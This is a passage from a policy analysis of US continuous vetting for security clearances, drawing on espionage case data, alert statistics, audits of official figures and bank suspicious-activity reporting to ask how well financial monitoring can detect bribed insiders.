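In that kind of search, investigators know what was betrayed, so they can start with a few hundred people instead of millions, and they may have dates to compare with a suspect's deposits. Continuous vetting has far less information to work with, because it has to pick out a suspicious payment before anyone knows that a crime has taken place. It could expose a spy much sooner, though, which matters when the harm is as severe as it was here.

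### The record of 209 Americans

Ames is a poor guide to the typical case because he earned so much from spying. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) found that only four of 209 Americans involved in espionage or related offences made $1 million or more. Herbig worked for a contractor to the Defense Department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center.

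The study draws mainly on press reports, books and other open sources. Researchers coded each person's background, job, methods, motives and punishment, and Herbig divided the people into three groups by the date they began spying. The study's broad definition of espionage includes failed attempts, leaks to the press, illegal exports and theft of trade secrets. It also covers some people who were never convicted, such as defectors. The table below shows how much these people were paid, excluding the 37 for whom Herbig had no payment data.

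| Total payment | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 41 | 34 |
| Under $10,000 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| $100,000 or more | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| People with payment data | 54 | 68 | 50 |

The share of spies who received nothing rose from 35% in the earliest group to 68% in the latest. Of the 50 spies in the latest group, four received at least $1,000 but less than $10,000, and only 12 (24%) received $10,000 or more. Even these larger sums could be hard to notice. A spy who received $50,000 over four years would have about $1,000 extra a month, which a family could spend on groceries and car repairs without attracting attention.

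Many of the spies who received no money had hoped for it. Across all three periods, 94 people were unpaid, and the authorities intercepted 46 of them before they could pass any information. Another 24 acted from ideology or loyalty to another country or cause and did not seek payment. Money was still the most common motive among recent spies, although two-thirds of them received none. Interception does not explain all the recent unpaid cases, because 34 people in the latest group received nothing and the authorities stopped only 19 in that group before they passed anything. At least 15 people therefore passed information without pay.

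Many spies also had little time to grow rich. About half of the latest group failed to pass information or spied for less than a year. Only 12 of the 67 spied for five years or more, so many of the others could have started and finished between two reinvestigations on the old five-year schedule for top secret clearances. Faster checks would help in such cases only if there was evidence to find.

Some of these people were outside the vetting system. In the latest group, 44% held no current clearance when they began spying. Brian Orr, a civilian computer engineer at an air force laboratory, retired in 2011 after losing his access and took technical data on the network that controls military satellites. He later sold it for $5,000 to an undercover FBI agent he thought represented China. Today's automated checks would have stopped covering him before the sale.

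### How the authorities caught them

The study counts every detection method mentioned in open sources, so one case may be counted several times. For spies who began after 1990, the total was 107. Surveillance accounted for 38 and tips for 24, together 58%. Telephone taps, confessions and offers to sell information made up another 27. The remaining 18 were classed as "other", which includes suspicious polygraph results, police searches during unrelated investigations, documents captured in Iraq and financial analysis of a person already under suspicion.

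One of the cases began with evidence unrelated to money. Hassan Abujihaad, a US Navy signalman, came to investigators' attention after police raided the London home of a man who ran a jihadist website. They found a disk with the planned movements of a navy battle group that included Abujihaad's ship. A former roommate, under arrest in a separate terrorism case, later told investigators how upset Abujihaad had been at news of the website owner's arrest.

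These counts suggest that financial analysis has been a minor method of catching spies, but they can't show how often money provided the first clue. Investigators usually need some reason to put a person under surveillance, and that reason may never become public. Herbig warns that the authorities often withhold details of how they caught a spy, and that what they release may be vague or doctored. A bank's confidential report could have started some of these cases without appearing in any press account.

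The study also ends in 2015, before the government began routine checks of suspicious financial activity across the cleared workforce. Its low figure for financial analysis may partly reflect how rarely anyone examined workers' finances. Its findings cover the older system of tips, interviews and counterintelligence work, and it gives no detection rate for the system that replaced it.

### Does debt predict who will spy?

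Caught spies are a biased sample. Some are caught when they offer secrets to an undercover agent, often before anyone has paid them, which inflates the share who received nothing. Someone who takes a large bribe, hides it well and is careful in other ways may never be caught. Past cases could therefore understate how much successful spies earn and how many of them live modestly. They may also be a poor guide to other forms of corruption, such as a single payment to a technician for disabling a system.

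Another weakness in the evidence about debt is that investigators examine a spy's finances far more closely than an innocent colleague's, so they are more likely to find money trouble. Spies also have reason to stress their debts afterwards, because desperation is a more sympathetic motive than greed, and Herbig notes that offenders tend to see their past intentions in a generous light once caught. Ames described his debts after his arrest, although the separation agreement confirms that he had them.

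Even if debt and espionage were linked, debt would be of little use for identifying individual spies. GAO counted about 8,400 cleared workers with unpaid federal tax in 2012. Herbig found 67 people who began espionage or related offences from 1990 to 2015, many of them without a clearance. If all 67 had been among those tax debtors, more than 99% of the debtors would still have been innocent. The CIA Inspector General made the same point about alcohol in the Ames case, arguing that spies are so few and heavy drinkers so many that drinking alone cannot indicate espionage.

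A fair test would compare spies with cleared colleagues of similar age, rank and pay who did not spy, using financial records from before the spying began. Herbig's data include only offenders, so they could show that many spies were in debt, but not that debt was more common among spies than among their colleagues.

Paying attention to debt is still worthwhile if the aim is to reduce a worker's vulnerability rather than to identify a traitor. A repayment plan costs the government little and may remove the weakness a recruiter could most easily exploit. But workers who expect to lose their clearance over a debt may hide it, which puts them under more pressure and lets a recruiter threaten to expose them. Guideline F is meant to prevent this by giving workers credit for seeking help and telling the truth, but they will respond to that only if they believe adjudicators apply it.

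Unexplained wealth is rarer than debt and harder to excuse, so it deserves a quicker response. Asking Ames's banks where his money came from was the decisive step in his case, and the CIA could have done that within weeks of the colleague's tip.

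## How many alerts does continuous vetting raise, and what becomes of them?

Since mid-2025 the automated checks have produced between about 50,000 and 125,000 new alerts a quarter. Most seem to concern debt, crime, alcohol or drugs. The government does not publish how many alerts led to someone losing a clearance, or how many concern espionage or bribery. Even if the checks flagged a fair share of corrupt workers, each real case would probably be among thousands of unrelated alerts, so a lot would depend on the people who review them.

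### From database match to decision

Suppose a credit bureau records a $9,000 debt in collection against a cleared technician. The technician's agency uses one of the two monitoring systems GAO identifies, DCSA's Mirador or ODNI's Continuous Evaluation System. The system matches the record to the technician's personal details and raises an alert.

A reviewer first confirms that the debt belongs to the technician and not to someone with a similar name, then checks whether the agency already knows about it. The council that oversees vetting reform counts the debt as a "reported alert" if the technician or a third party has reported it, and as an "actionable alert" if not. As Jones points out, "actionable" means only that there is new information to review. It is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the technician keeps access for the time being.

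The reviewer can close the case if the debt is trivial. If it looks serious, DCSA opens an investigation, which usually means contacting the technician. According to Jamison, DCSA has had difficulty reaching some of the people whose records set off alerts.

An adjudicator then weighs the facts under the published guidelines and decides whether the technician may keep the clearance. In some cases, the agency may skip the investigation. A commenter on ClearanceJobs Blog's *Update on DoD Continuous Evaluation Alert Statistics*, who appeared to work on such cases, wrote that an agency may instead send the worker a letter saying it intends to revoke the clearance, and the worker can then rebut the letter.

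Agencies can act much faster when the danger is urgent. Bertuca (2021), in *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*, reported a case from January of that year in which DCSA received a terrorism alert three days after enrolling someone whose next periodic reinvestigation was eight years away. Another agency was already investigating the person over possible plans to target US facilities, and an arrest followed. The alert drew on that existing investigation, and a bribe that nobody has noticed would have no such file to match.

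### Alert volumes and the queue behind them

ClearanceJobs Blog reported that by June 2019 DCSA had enrolled about 1.35 million clearance holders and had received 81,260 alerts since fiscal 2017. Czyz told Congress that alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025.

Enrolment alone can't explain that rise, because the Defense Department had already enrolled its 3.6 million cleared staff by late 2021. The new data sources added in the move to stage 1.5 are a more likely cause, because they contain records that the earlier checks did not cover and can flag old problems as well as new ones.

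Actionable alerts peaked at about 125,000 in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, then dropped to about 50,000 and 53,000 in the next two quarters. Jones estimated these figures by measuring the bars against the axis in a Performance Accountability Council chart that doesn't give the numbers. The same method reproduces the two figures that Czyz gave, which is some reassurance that the estimates are accurate.

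The council has not explained the fall. Its chart counts alerts "triaged", so the total depends on how many alerts staff process as well as how many the software raises. The first low quarter included a government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025, but the next quarter was almost as low, so the shutdown explains at most part of the fall. Staff may have worked through a backlog in 2025, or DCSA may have changed its rules for filtering out minor matches.

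The Performance Accountability Council's report for the first quarter of fiscal 2026 also gave an average of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. With about 3.8 million enrolled, that is roughly 43,000 alerts, reasonably close to Jones's estimate for the quarter. The rate covers everyone in continuous vetting, including public trust staff whose records went through fewer checks, so the rate for cleared workers alone may be higher.

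Investigators have more work even though alerts have fallen. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the number of cases awaiting investigation after an alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The increase equals about a third of the new alerts Jones counted in the previous quarter. These cases helped push DCSA's pending investigations from a low of 98,000 in January to more than 152,000. (The Performance Accountability Council's main report for the same quarter gives 121,000, apparently because it counts fewer types of case.) Some of the new cases may stem from the surge of alerts in 2025, and others may be work that agencies would once have handled through a reinvestigation.

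Defense Department adjudicators have had to divide their time between alerts and other work for years. In May 2020 they had about 42,000 security tasks in hand besides completed background investigations, according to DCSA's *FY20 NDAA HR2500 House Report Response*. These tasks included alerts, incident reports and customer service requests.

Delays in resolving alerts can harm innocent workers. LaToya Coleman of the contractor MANTECH told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new posts or programmes, Jamison reported. Coleman asked DCSA to provide expected processing times and let company security officers help resolve alerts. Delays can also let a worker who has taken a bribe keep their existing access, unless the agency sees enough danger to suspend it.

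### What the alerts are about

The fullest public breakdown dates from June 2019. It sorts alerts by the adjudicative guideline they fall under, as the table shows.

| Subject | Alerts | Share of categorised alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | 30,858 | 55% |
| Crime | 14,426 | 26% |
| Alcohol | 5,149 | 9% |
| Drugs | 4,204 | 8% |
| Sexual behaviour | 813 | 1% |
| Allegiance to the United States | 183 | Under 1% |
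| Personal conduct | 9 | Under 1% |
| No category given | 25,618 | – |

Financial alerts make up 55% of the 55,642 alerts with a category, but only 38% of all 81,260 alerts. ClearanceJobs Blog does not explain why the two totals differ. It notes that no alerts fell under the guidelines for foreign influence and foreign preference, the two most obviously connected with recruitment by another country.

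This breakdown has no category for bribery or espionage. A bribe could appear under finances, but so could an unpaid medical bill, because that guideline covers both debt and unexplained affluence. No published figures separate the two, so it is unclear how often the checks find unexplained affluence.

Later figures are more limited but show a similar pattern. ClearanceJobs Blog's *8,000 Continuous Vetting Alerts Were Not Reported Beforehand by Clearance Holders* reports 19,000 alerts on 14,000 contractor staff, about 6% of those with clearances, during part of fiscal 2021. Most of the alerts concerned crime or money.

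In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security rated 92% of its alerts low risk, 6% medium and 2% high, and gave an average review time of 13 days, according to Jamison. It also said it had handled more than 500,000 alerts in the latest quarter, about ten times Jones's recent estimates for DCSA. The department must be counting something different, perhaps every database match before anyone removes duplicates and errors. Even so, 2% of 500,000 is 10,000 high-risk alerts in three months, and only a tiny fraction of those could involve spies. "High risk" probably covers matters such as arrests for violence.

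### The missing outcomes

No published figure shows how many alerts led to a revocation, a suspension, a criminal referral, or a finding of espionage or bribery. DCSA has publicised individual successes such as the terrorism case, but without totals these cannot show how often the system works.

Part of the reason is how ODNI collects data. Agencies must report how many clearance decisions they complete each quarter, including denials and revocations. But GAO found that ODNI's instructions for that count cover only decisions made after an initial investigation or a reinvestigation, so it presumably omits workers who lose a clearance because of an alert. As reinvestigations disappear, the count will cover less of what happens to people already in post.

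The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, included decisions on alerts anyway. It reported 839 completed decisions on contractors' top secret clearances in one quarter, while GAO's own analysis found 142.

Kyzer (2021) wrote in *Security Clearance Reporting Central in GAO's Latest Recommendations* that GAO's main criticism of the reform that year was that it had no process for evaluating continuous vetting. ODNI had considered some measures for agencies to report but decided not to adopt them. Five years later, DCSA's branch chief for personnel security, Tom Giancoli, said the agency was collecting more information on how it manages and resolves alerts, according to Jamison.

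The government may have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A precise count of spies caught through bank reports could help a foreign intelligence service judge which payments are safe. The case for secrecy is weaker for the total number of clearances revoked, which would reveal little about methods and would let Congress see whether the alerts lead to anything.

### How reliable are the official figures?

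In December 2025, GAO published an audit of the data that ODNI uses to oversee clearances. The auditors examined 305 statistics that seven agencies had supplied for the third quarter of fiscal 2024, recalculating most of them from the agencies' own case records. They found that 118 were inaccurate and another 73 were missing or incomplete, which together made up 63% of the total. About half of the inaccurate statistics were off by 50% or more.

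The worst results were for the statistics on how long clearances took, which ODNI watches most closely. Of these 42 statistics, 36 were wrong. Most of the errors came from DCSA, which should have dropped the slowest 10% of cases once and averaged the rest, but dropped the slowest 10% again at each stage. This made every stage look faster than it was. DCSA did this from 2020 through 2024, and the Performance Accountability Council published the results.

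Two of the measures dealt with alerts:

- **Time to adjudicate an alert.** GAO could check this for six agencies. Two had reported inaccurate figures and four had reported incomplete data or none.
- **Time to remove someone's access after a confirmed alert that suggests an imminent threat.** Six of the seven agencies had incomplete data. DCSA did not report a figure because its systems do not record one.

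The second gap is more serious. The agency that runs most of the programme could not say how long it takes for a worker to lose access after an alert. If a cleared worker were about to sabotage a network, the alert could be useless unless the worker lost access in time.

GAO's sample was not designed to represent the whole government, although the seven agencies in it report on more than 90% of people with clearances. Its method could also miss errors, because a figure based on a wrong entry in an agency's case records would still appear correct. GAO did not audit the quarterly alert totals or the rate of 1.13 per hundred, so its findings are a reason for caution about those numbers but do not show that they are wrong.

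ODNI neither accepted nor rejected the four recommendations. It objected to parts of them, saying it lacked the infrastructure and expertise to carry out audits. The Performance Accountability Council later said ODNI would act on the recommendations. In July 2026 GAO was still pressing ODNI to carry out its priority recommendations on vetting, according to *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026).

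Better data would help only if someone used it, and ODNI officials told GAO that, of the data they collect, they use only the figures on speed to measure progress towards their goals.

### How many alerts would involve a corrupted worker?

Without outcome data, the best available approach is to work out what the numbers would look like under stated assumptions. The following example uses four:

- Continuous vetting covers 4 million people, slightly more than the current estimate of 3.8 million.
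- At any one time, 40 of them are corrupted. This is a guess. It allows for many who are never caught, since Herbig's data for 1990 to 2015 include fewer than three new offenders a year.
- The detection rate is 30%, meaning that in a year the checks raise one relevant alert on 12 of the 40. This is also a guess, since nobody has published a measurement.
- The checks raise 4.5 alerts a year for every hundred people, four times the council's quarterly rate.

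The base rate is then 40 in 4 million, or one in 100,000. The checks raise 180,000 alerts a year, of which 12, or one in 15,000, concern corrupted workers.

Such an alert still raises the chance that a given worker is corrupted from one in 100,000 to one in 15,000, an increase of nearly seven times. This factor is the 30% detection rate divided by the 4.5% alert rate for all workers. If corrupted workers set off alerts no more often than their colleagues, only about two of the 40 would do so in a year, probably for reasons unrelated to the bribe.

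The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Real cases | Alerts to review | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 12 | 180,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Detection rate doubles to 60% | 24 | 180,000 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Checks flag every corrupted worker | 40 | 180,000 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Alerts stay at their 2025 peak all year | 12 | 500,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Reviewers look only at financial alerts (55%), which include all 12 cases | 12 | 99,000 | 1 in 8,250 |
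| Ranking puts half the real cases in the top 2% of alerts | 6 | 3,600 | 1 in 600 |
| Detection doubles and ranking works as above | 12 | 3,600 | 1 in 300 |

Doubling the detection rate would be a large achievement, because it would bring 12 more corrupted workers to reviewers' attention. But it would barely change the reviewers' task, since even perfect detection would leave 4,499 other alerts for every one that flags a corrupted worker.

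Ranking improves the yield far more, but in the example it leaves six of the 12 flagged cases among the 176,400 alerts that get less attention. It also works only if a bribed worker's alert differs in some way from a gambler's or a small business owner's. A ranking no better than chance would put fewer than one real case a year in the top 2%.

Alerts are hard to rank well because there are few known spies to learn from, which also makes the system hard to judge. Software usually learns to rank from past alerts whose outcomes are known. A model trained on past revocations would get better at predicting revocations, most of which probably have nothing to do with bribery. DCSA already uses AI in vetting. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a DCSA official described having it make very small decisions and then pass the results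 to a human. That could speed up routine work, but it would not provide more examples of known spies.

If each alert took an hour to review, 180,000 would occupy about 100 full-time staff, which is affordable. The greater difficulty is that reviewers would rarely see a real case. A reviewer who handled 1,800 alerts a year would come across a corrupted worker about once every eight years, and might well close the case without recognising it. If reviewers recognised half of the real cases, the checks would expose six of the 40 corrupted workers in a year, not 12.

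These figures depend heavily on two guesses, the number of corrupted workers and the detection rate, so they are useful for comparing changes but not for forecasting. If there were 400 corrupted workers instead of 40, every yield in the table would be ten times higher. If the detection rate were 3% instead of 30%, the starting yield would be one in 150,000. The 30% rate may well be too high for bribery, since most of the recent spies in Herbig's data received little or no money.

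### Catching ordinary problems early

Defenders of continuous vetting can fairly reply that its everyday purpose is to find crime, debt and drug use while officials can still do something about them, and that catching spies was never its main aim. By that standard an alert about a drunk-driving arrest is a success, even though it counts as noise in the example above. The government would want to know about most of these problems anyway, so finding any bribes along the way takes little extra work.

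Some evidence supports this view. The Performance Accountability Council cites a DCSA estimate that the checks identify problem behaviour, on average, three years earlier than the old system did for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. The first figure fits the old schedule well, because the average wait for the next review was half of a five- or six-year cycle. The second looks high, since half of a ten-year cycle is five years. Late reinvestigations might explain the difference, but the council does not say how DCSA made the estimate.

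Early help with debt may also prevent some bribery. It could prevent more cases of spying than the alerts expose, though crimes that never happen are harder to count.

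## How much illicit money does bank monitoring catch?

The 30% detection rate in the worked example was a guess, and it is probably too high for bribes. The "suspicious financial activity" check depends on banks and other firms reporting a payment first, and nobody has measured what share of illicit payments US banks notice. The closest public figure is that 27% of FBI corruption investigations in fiscal 2025 were linked to a report of suspicious activity or of a large cash transaction.

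### From customer profile to report

Monitoring starts with a profile of the customer's expected activity, such as a salary from a known employer, a mortgage payment and ordinary card spending. The bank builds this profile when the customer opens an account. It also verifies their identity and rates how likely they are to be involved in crime.

Software then compares transactions with that picture. Some programs apply fixed rules, such as flagging a burst of cash deposits, and others use statistical models to score how unusual a transaction is. A match produces an alert, but so can a teller who notices something odd or a police inquiry about the customer. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, lists four further stages: managing the alerts, deciding whether to report, filing the report and continuing to watch the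 customer. A breakdown at any stage can stop the bank from filing a report.

Suppose a cleared technician's account receives $30,000 from a foreign company that has never paid the technician before. The software raises an alert, and an analyst checks the account's history and may have the branch ask about the payment. According to FinCEN's review of fiscal 2025, a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it is not the type the customer would normally make and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. The analyst therefore doesn't need evidence of bribery to report the payment. But a plausible explanation can persuade the analyst not to report it, just as Ames's colleagues accepted the story that his money came from family.

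If the bank files a report, the vetting system can match it to the technician's personal details and raise an alert. Criminal investigators with access to the database may also find the report.

The bank may know the technician's employer and job title, but it usually doesn't know that the technician has a clearance or looks after a critical network. Its analyst can judge whether a payment is odd for someone on that salary, but not how much damage the technician could do. A bribe to one of the three or four people who hold the keys to a cipher system therefore gets no more attention than the same sum paid to anyone else.

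### How many alerts lead anywhere?

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 large US banks by their trade group, gives the fullest public figures on the early stages. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. Some of the banks also recorded when law enforcement contacted them about a report, which happened for a median of 4% of reports. If that rate held across all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry.

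That calculation is rough, because a single report may draw on several alerts. The 4% also understates how much agencies use the reports, since an investigator can read a report in the database without contacting the bank. The survey left out small banks, and the institute's members have an interest in showing that the current rules waste effort. A survey by the consultancy EY (2018) of banks in Europe and neighbouring regions found that the share of alerts that became reports had not improved since 2014.

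The number of reports has grown a lot since then. Banks and other firms filed more than 2.3 million suspicious activity reports in 2019, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022). FinCEN counted 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, including 2.8 million from banks and credit unions and 1.26 million from money services businesses. Firms also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports. About 1.25 million of the suspicious activity reports concerned structuring, or splitting up cash transactions to avoid a currency report. FinCEN's published categories do not list bribery separately.

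It is harder to find out whether the reports helped anyone. GAO found that law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use the reports or whether the reports affect the outcome of a case, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones are worth filing. Congress had ordered the Justice Department to give the Treasury annual statistics, including how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions. None of the agencies the department contacted supplied those statistics, because they had trouble connecting reports to case outcomes in their data systems. According to GAO's web page on the audit, the department has since carried out both of GAO's recommendations, and its second annual report contained more statistics.

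### The dispute over the reports' value

Banks complain that they do a lot of work for little result. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) surveyed 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets and estimated that each suspicious activity report took 21.41 hours of staff time. FinCEN's estimate was 1.98 hours. If all 2.8 million reports from banks and credit unions took 21.41 hours, they would occupy about 30,000 full-time staff, although smaller banks may have simpler cases. But GAO found in 2020 that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act took up only about 2% of operating expenses at the smaller institutions it reviewed and less than 1% at the larger ones.

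Baer (2017), who later headed the Bank Policy Institute, blamed the way government examiners grade banks. Baer told a House committee that law enforcement would like banks to invest in teams that look for serious crime in new ways, but examiners are not allowed to know about a bank's successes, so they count alerts, reports and compliance staff instead. Banks have good reason to file doubtful reports, because an examiner may penalise them for a missing report but not for a useless one. A lawyer at the firm Adams & Reese, describing the result from experience, said that many reports were based on cash thresholds or on unusual but lawful conduct, and often left out the details that investigators needed.

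Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, goes further and argues for ending the Bank Secrecy Act. Anthony, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, starts from FinCEN's figure that 11.7% of the investigations opened by the IRS's criminal investigators in fiscal 2025 began with a report filed under the Act. There was no count of that year's investigations yet, so Anthony estimated 2,631 from earlier years and concluded that about 275 had begun with a report. That number appears to cover only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report, and including other reports brings it to about 308. Both numbers are tiny compared with the millions of reports filed, but they cover only the IRS, and Anthony notes that FinCEN didn't say how many FBI investigations began with a report.

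The Treasury defends the reports as useful both as leads and as evidence in cases already open. Of about 1,400 database users who answered FinCEN's survey, 90% said the data had helped them identify new leads and 86% said they had used it to open a new investigation or examination. Anthony objects that the response rate was low and that these answers conflict with the 11.7%. The response rate is a fair objection, but the figures are compatible, because an investigator who had opened just one case from a report would count towards the 86% even if most of their cases began in other ways.

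The IRS figures support part of each side's argument. The main subject appeared in at least one report in 88.6% of the cases that IRS criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7% of investigations began with a report.

This matters less for continuous vetting than for the police. An IRS investigator has to choose which of millions of reports to pursue, whereas the vetting system searches for reports on a known list of people. It can therefore raise an alert from a report that no investigator has followed up, as it might have done with the report of Ames's first large cash deposit. The weak point for vetting is that the bank may not file a report at all.

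### Yield and detection rate

A bank can have a low yield and still detect most of the customers who receive illicit money. Suppose 100 of a bank's million customers do. If the bank reports 4,000 customers, including 80 of those 100, its yield is 2% and its detection rate is 80%. If it reports only 50 customers, including 10 of the 100, its yield rises to 20% but its detection rate falls to 10%. The follow-up figures don't measure detection, and they are weak evidence about yield because a report that nobody follows up may still concern a real crime.

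To measure the detection rate, researchers would need to know how many of a set of known illicit payments the banks had reported. FinCEN's figures on FBI investigations come closest. In fiscal 2025, the share of active investigations linked to suspicious activity or currency transaction reports ranged from 15.1% for international terrorism to 47.6% for a programme against organised drug crime. For public corruption it was 27.4%. FinCEN gave no figure for counterintelligence, the FBI's work against spies.

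The 27.4% is probably too high as a detection rate for bribes. It includes currency transaction reports, which record cash transactions whether or not the bank finds them suspicious. Some banks may have filed only after an FBI inquiry drew their attention to a customer, and some reports may concern something other than the bribe. Corruption that leads to an investigation is also likely to be easier to notice than corruption that never does. However, FinCEN may have counted only reports filed that year, which would lower the figure if some of the other subjects appeared in earlier reports.

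Another common approach is to divide the money that governments seize by an estimate of all criminal proceeds. This is an even worse measure of bank monitoring. The total is itself a guess, and money that a bank reports promptly can still go unseized if the police ignore the report or the money leaves the country. The IRS cases that went forward for prosecution in fiscal 2023 to 2025 led to an average of $799 million in seized assets, apparently per year, but nobody knows how much of that the banks had noticed.

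Illicit payments are much easier to catch when a victim reports them, as in fraud cases. FinCEN runs a programme that helps victims and their banks recover money stolen online. In fiscal 2025 they reported $362.6 million in losses through it, and FinCEN's foreign partners froze $182.2 million, about half. With a bribe, the payer and the worker both want the payment to go through, so the bank has to become suspicious without a victim's report.

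Monitoring can also fail across an entire bank. Meizlish (2026) reported in October, in *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine for Illicit Finance*, that the bank had been fined over its controls on illicit finance. FinCEN had imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, including one against TD Bank. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2026), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, evaluated the US as a whole, based on conditions at the time of a visit in March. Appel (2026) reported in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that the evaluators found the US falling short. The gaps include corporate transparency and the regulation of professionals outside finance, according to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026). A bank that can't tell who owns or controls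 a company will find it harder to recognise that company's payments as bribes.

### Could machine learning find more?

Statistical models could improve on fixed rules by sorting alerts so that analysts spend less time on harmless ones, and by finding patterns that no simple rule describes, such as one obscure payer sending money to several people who do the same sensitive job. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would count effective use of AI in a bank's favour. It would do the same for federated learning, which trains one model on several banks' data without pooling the data.

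Like the vetting system, banks have few confirmed cases to learn from, because they rarely find out whether a customer they reported was guilty. A model trained on analysts' past decisions could save a lot of time and raise the yield without catching any bribes that the analysts would have missed.

A claim that a new tool has halved false alerts is not evidence that it finds more crime. A bank could test whether it does by running the old and new systems on the same payments, including some from proven bribery cases, and comparing how many of the bribes each one flagged. The results would be most useful if the bribes were as small and ordinary-looking as those paid to many spies.

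### Rule changes in 2026

The government is moving towards fewer reports and more attention to serious threats. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks shift resources from lower-risk to higher-risk areas. Under the proposal, regulators could take certain actions against a bank that had set up a proper programme only for the most serious failures in running it. FinCEN concedes in the proposal that banks cannot detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. In July, the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules for the banks it supervises, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the April proposal would not itself change what banks must report.

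Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September that the department was considering higher thresholds for currency transaction reports and suspicious activity reports, and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). GAO calculated in 2020 that doubling the thresholds would have cut the number of currency transaction reports in 2018 by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21%.

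A $20,000 reporting threshold would have eliminated the reports on Ames's two cash deposits, leaving only the one on his exchange of Italian lira. But prices have roughly tripled since then, so deposits of the same real value would exceed $20,000 today.

Allowances for familiar customers would be more of a concern for vetting. A cleared worker with a regular salary and a twenty-year-old account is the sort of customer a bank would feel it knows. The worker really was trustworthy for most of those years, and a recruiter would benefit from the trust that built up. But if banks filed fewer reports about honest customers, vetting staff would have fewer alerts to clear.

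Regulators also withdrew a 2020 proposal in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). It would have given investigators more records by lowering the threshold at which banks must keep certain records of cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) describes a separate proposal from that month, which concerns the owners of companies that hold accounts and so would change little for a worker's personal account.

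### A modest payment to a salaried worker

A bank has a reasonable chance of noticing a bribe that arrives as a large lump sum, in cash or from an unfamiliar foreign source. A bribe of perhaps $1,000 a month is much harder to detect, because millions of honest households see changes of that size when a spouse takes part-time work, a lodger moves in or a parent helps with the bills. If a bank flagged them all, its analysts, and then vetting staff, would receive more alerts than they could review.

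The benchmark suggests a lower figure than the 30% in the earlier example. Of the 50 recent spies in Herbig's data whose payment status is known, 16 (32%) received any money. If banks reported 27% of the paid workers, the same share as in the FBI's corruption cases, their reports would flag about 9% of all corrupted workers. In the example, that would be three or four of the 40 corrupted workers instead of 12.

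Even 9% is an overestimate if most payments are small. But the true figure could be higher if uncaught spies tend to earn more than those in Herbig's data, because more of them will have received sums that a bank might notice.

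## Can a cryptocurrency payment to an insider be traced?

Investigators can often trace a cryptocurrency payment if they know who sent it or suspect who received it, and if the money passes through an exchange that checks its customers' identities. Continuous vetting starts without a known sender or a suspected recipient, and with no assurance that the money went through such an exchange. None of the seven categories of data that ODNI lists covers cryptocurrency ledgers, so the automated checks would normally pick up a payment only if an exchange or a bank reported it. When the FBI caught Jonathan Toebbe, a naval engineer who took $100,000 in cryptocurrency, the case began with a letter offering secrets rather than the payment.

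### A public ledger without names

Bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, uses a public ledger called a blockchain, which lists every transaction since 2009. Thousands of computers hold copies of the ledger, and no bank or company keeps the accounts. An address is a string of letters and numbers that can receive bitcoin, like an account number. The owner needs a matching private key, a secret number that works like a password, to spend the money. A wallet is the software or device that stores these keys, and one wallet can manage hundreds of addresses.

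The ledger records the time, amount and addresses of each transaction but no names. A federal judge therefore called cryptocurrency transactions "both uniquely anonymous and uniquely public", in a ruling quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test*. An investigator who identifies an address's owner can see everything the address has sent or received without asking a bank. The record is permanent, so a payment missed this year could still become evidence in ten years.

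### From an address to a name

Blockchain analytics links addresses to one another and to real people. Investigators usually begin by grouping addresses that fund the same payment. Someone with 0.5 bitcoin at one address and 0.3 at another can combine them in a single payment of 0.8, but this requires the private keys to both addresses, so they probably have the same owner. Software can apply this "co-spend" reasoning across the whole ledger to build very large clusters of addresses. In one criminal case, government experts linked more than 900,000 addresses to a single service, according to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024).

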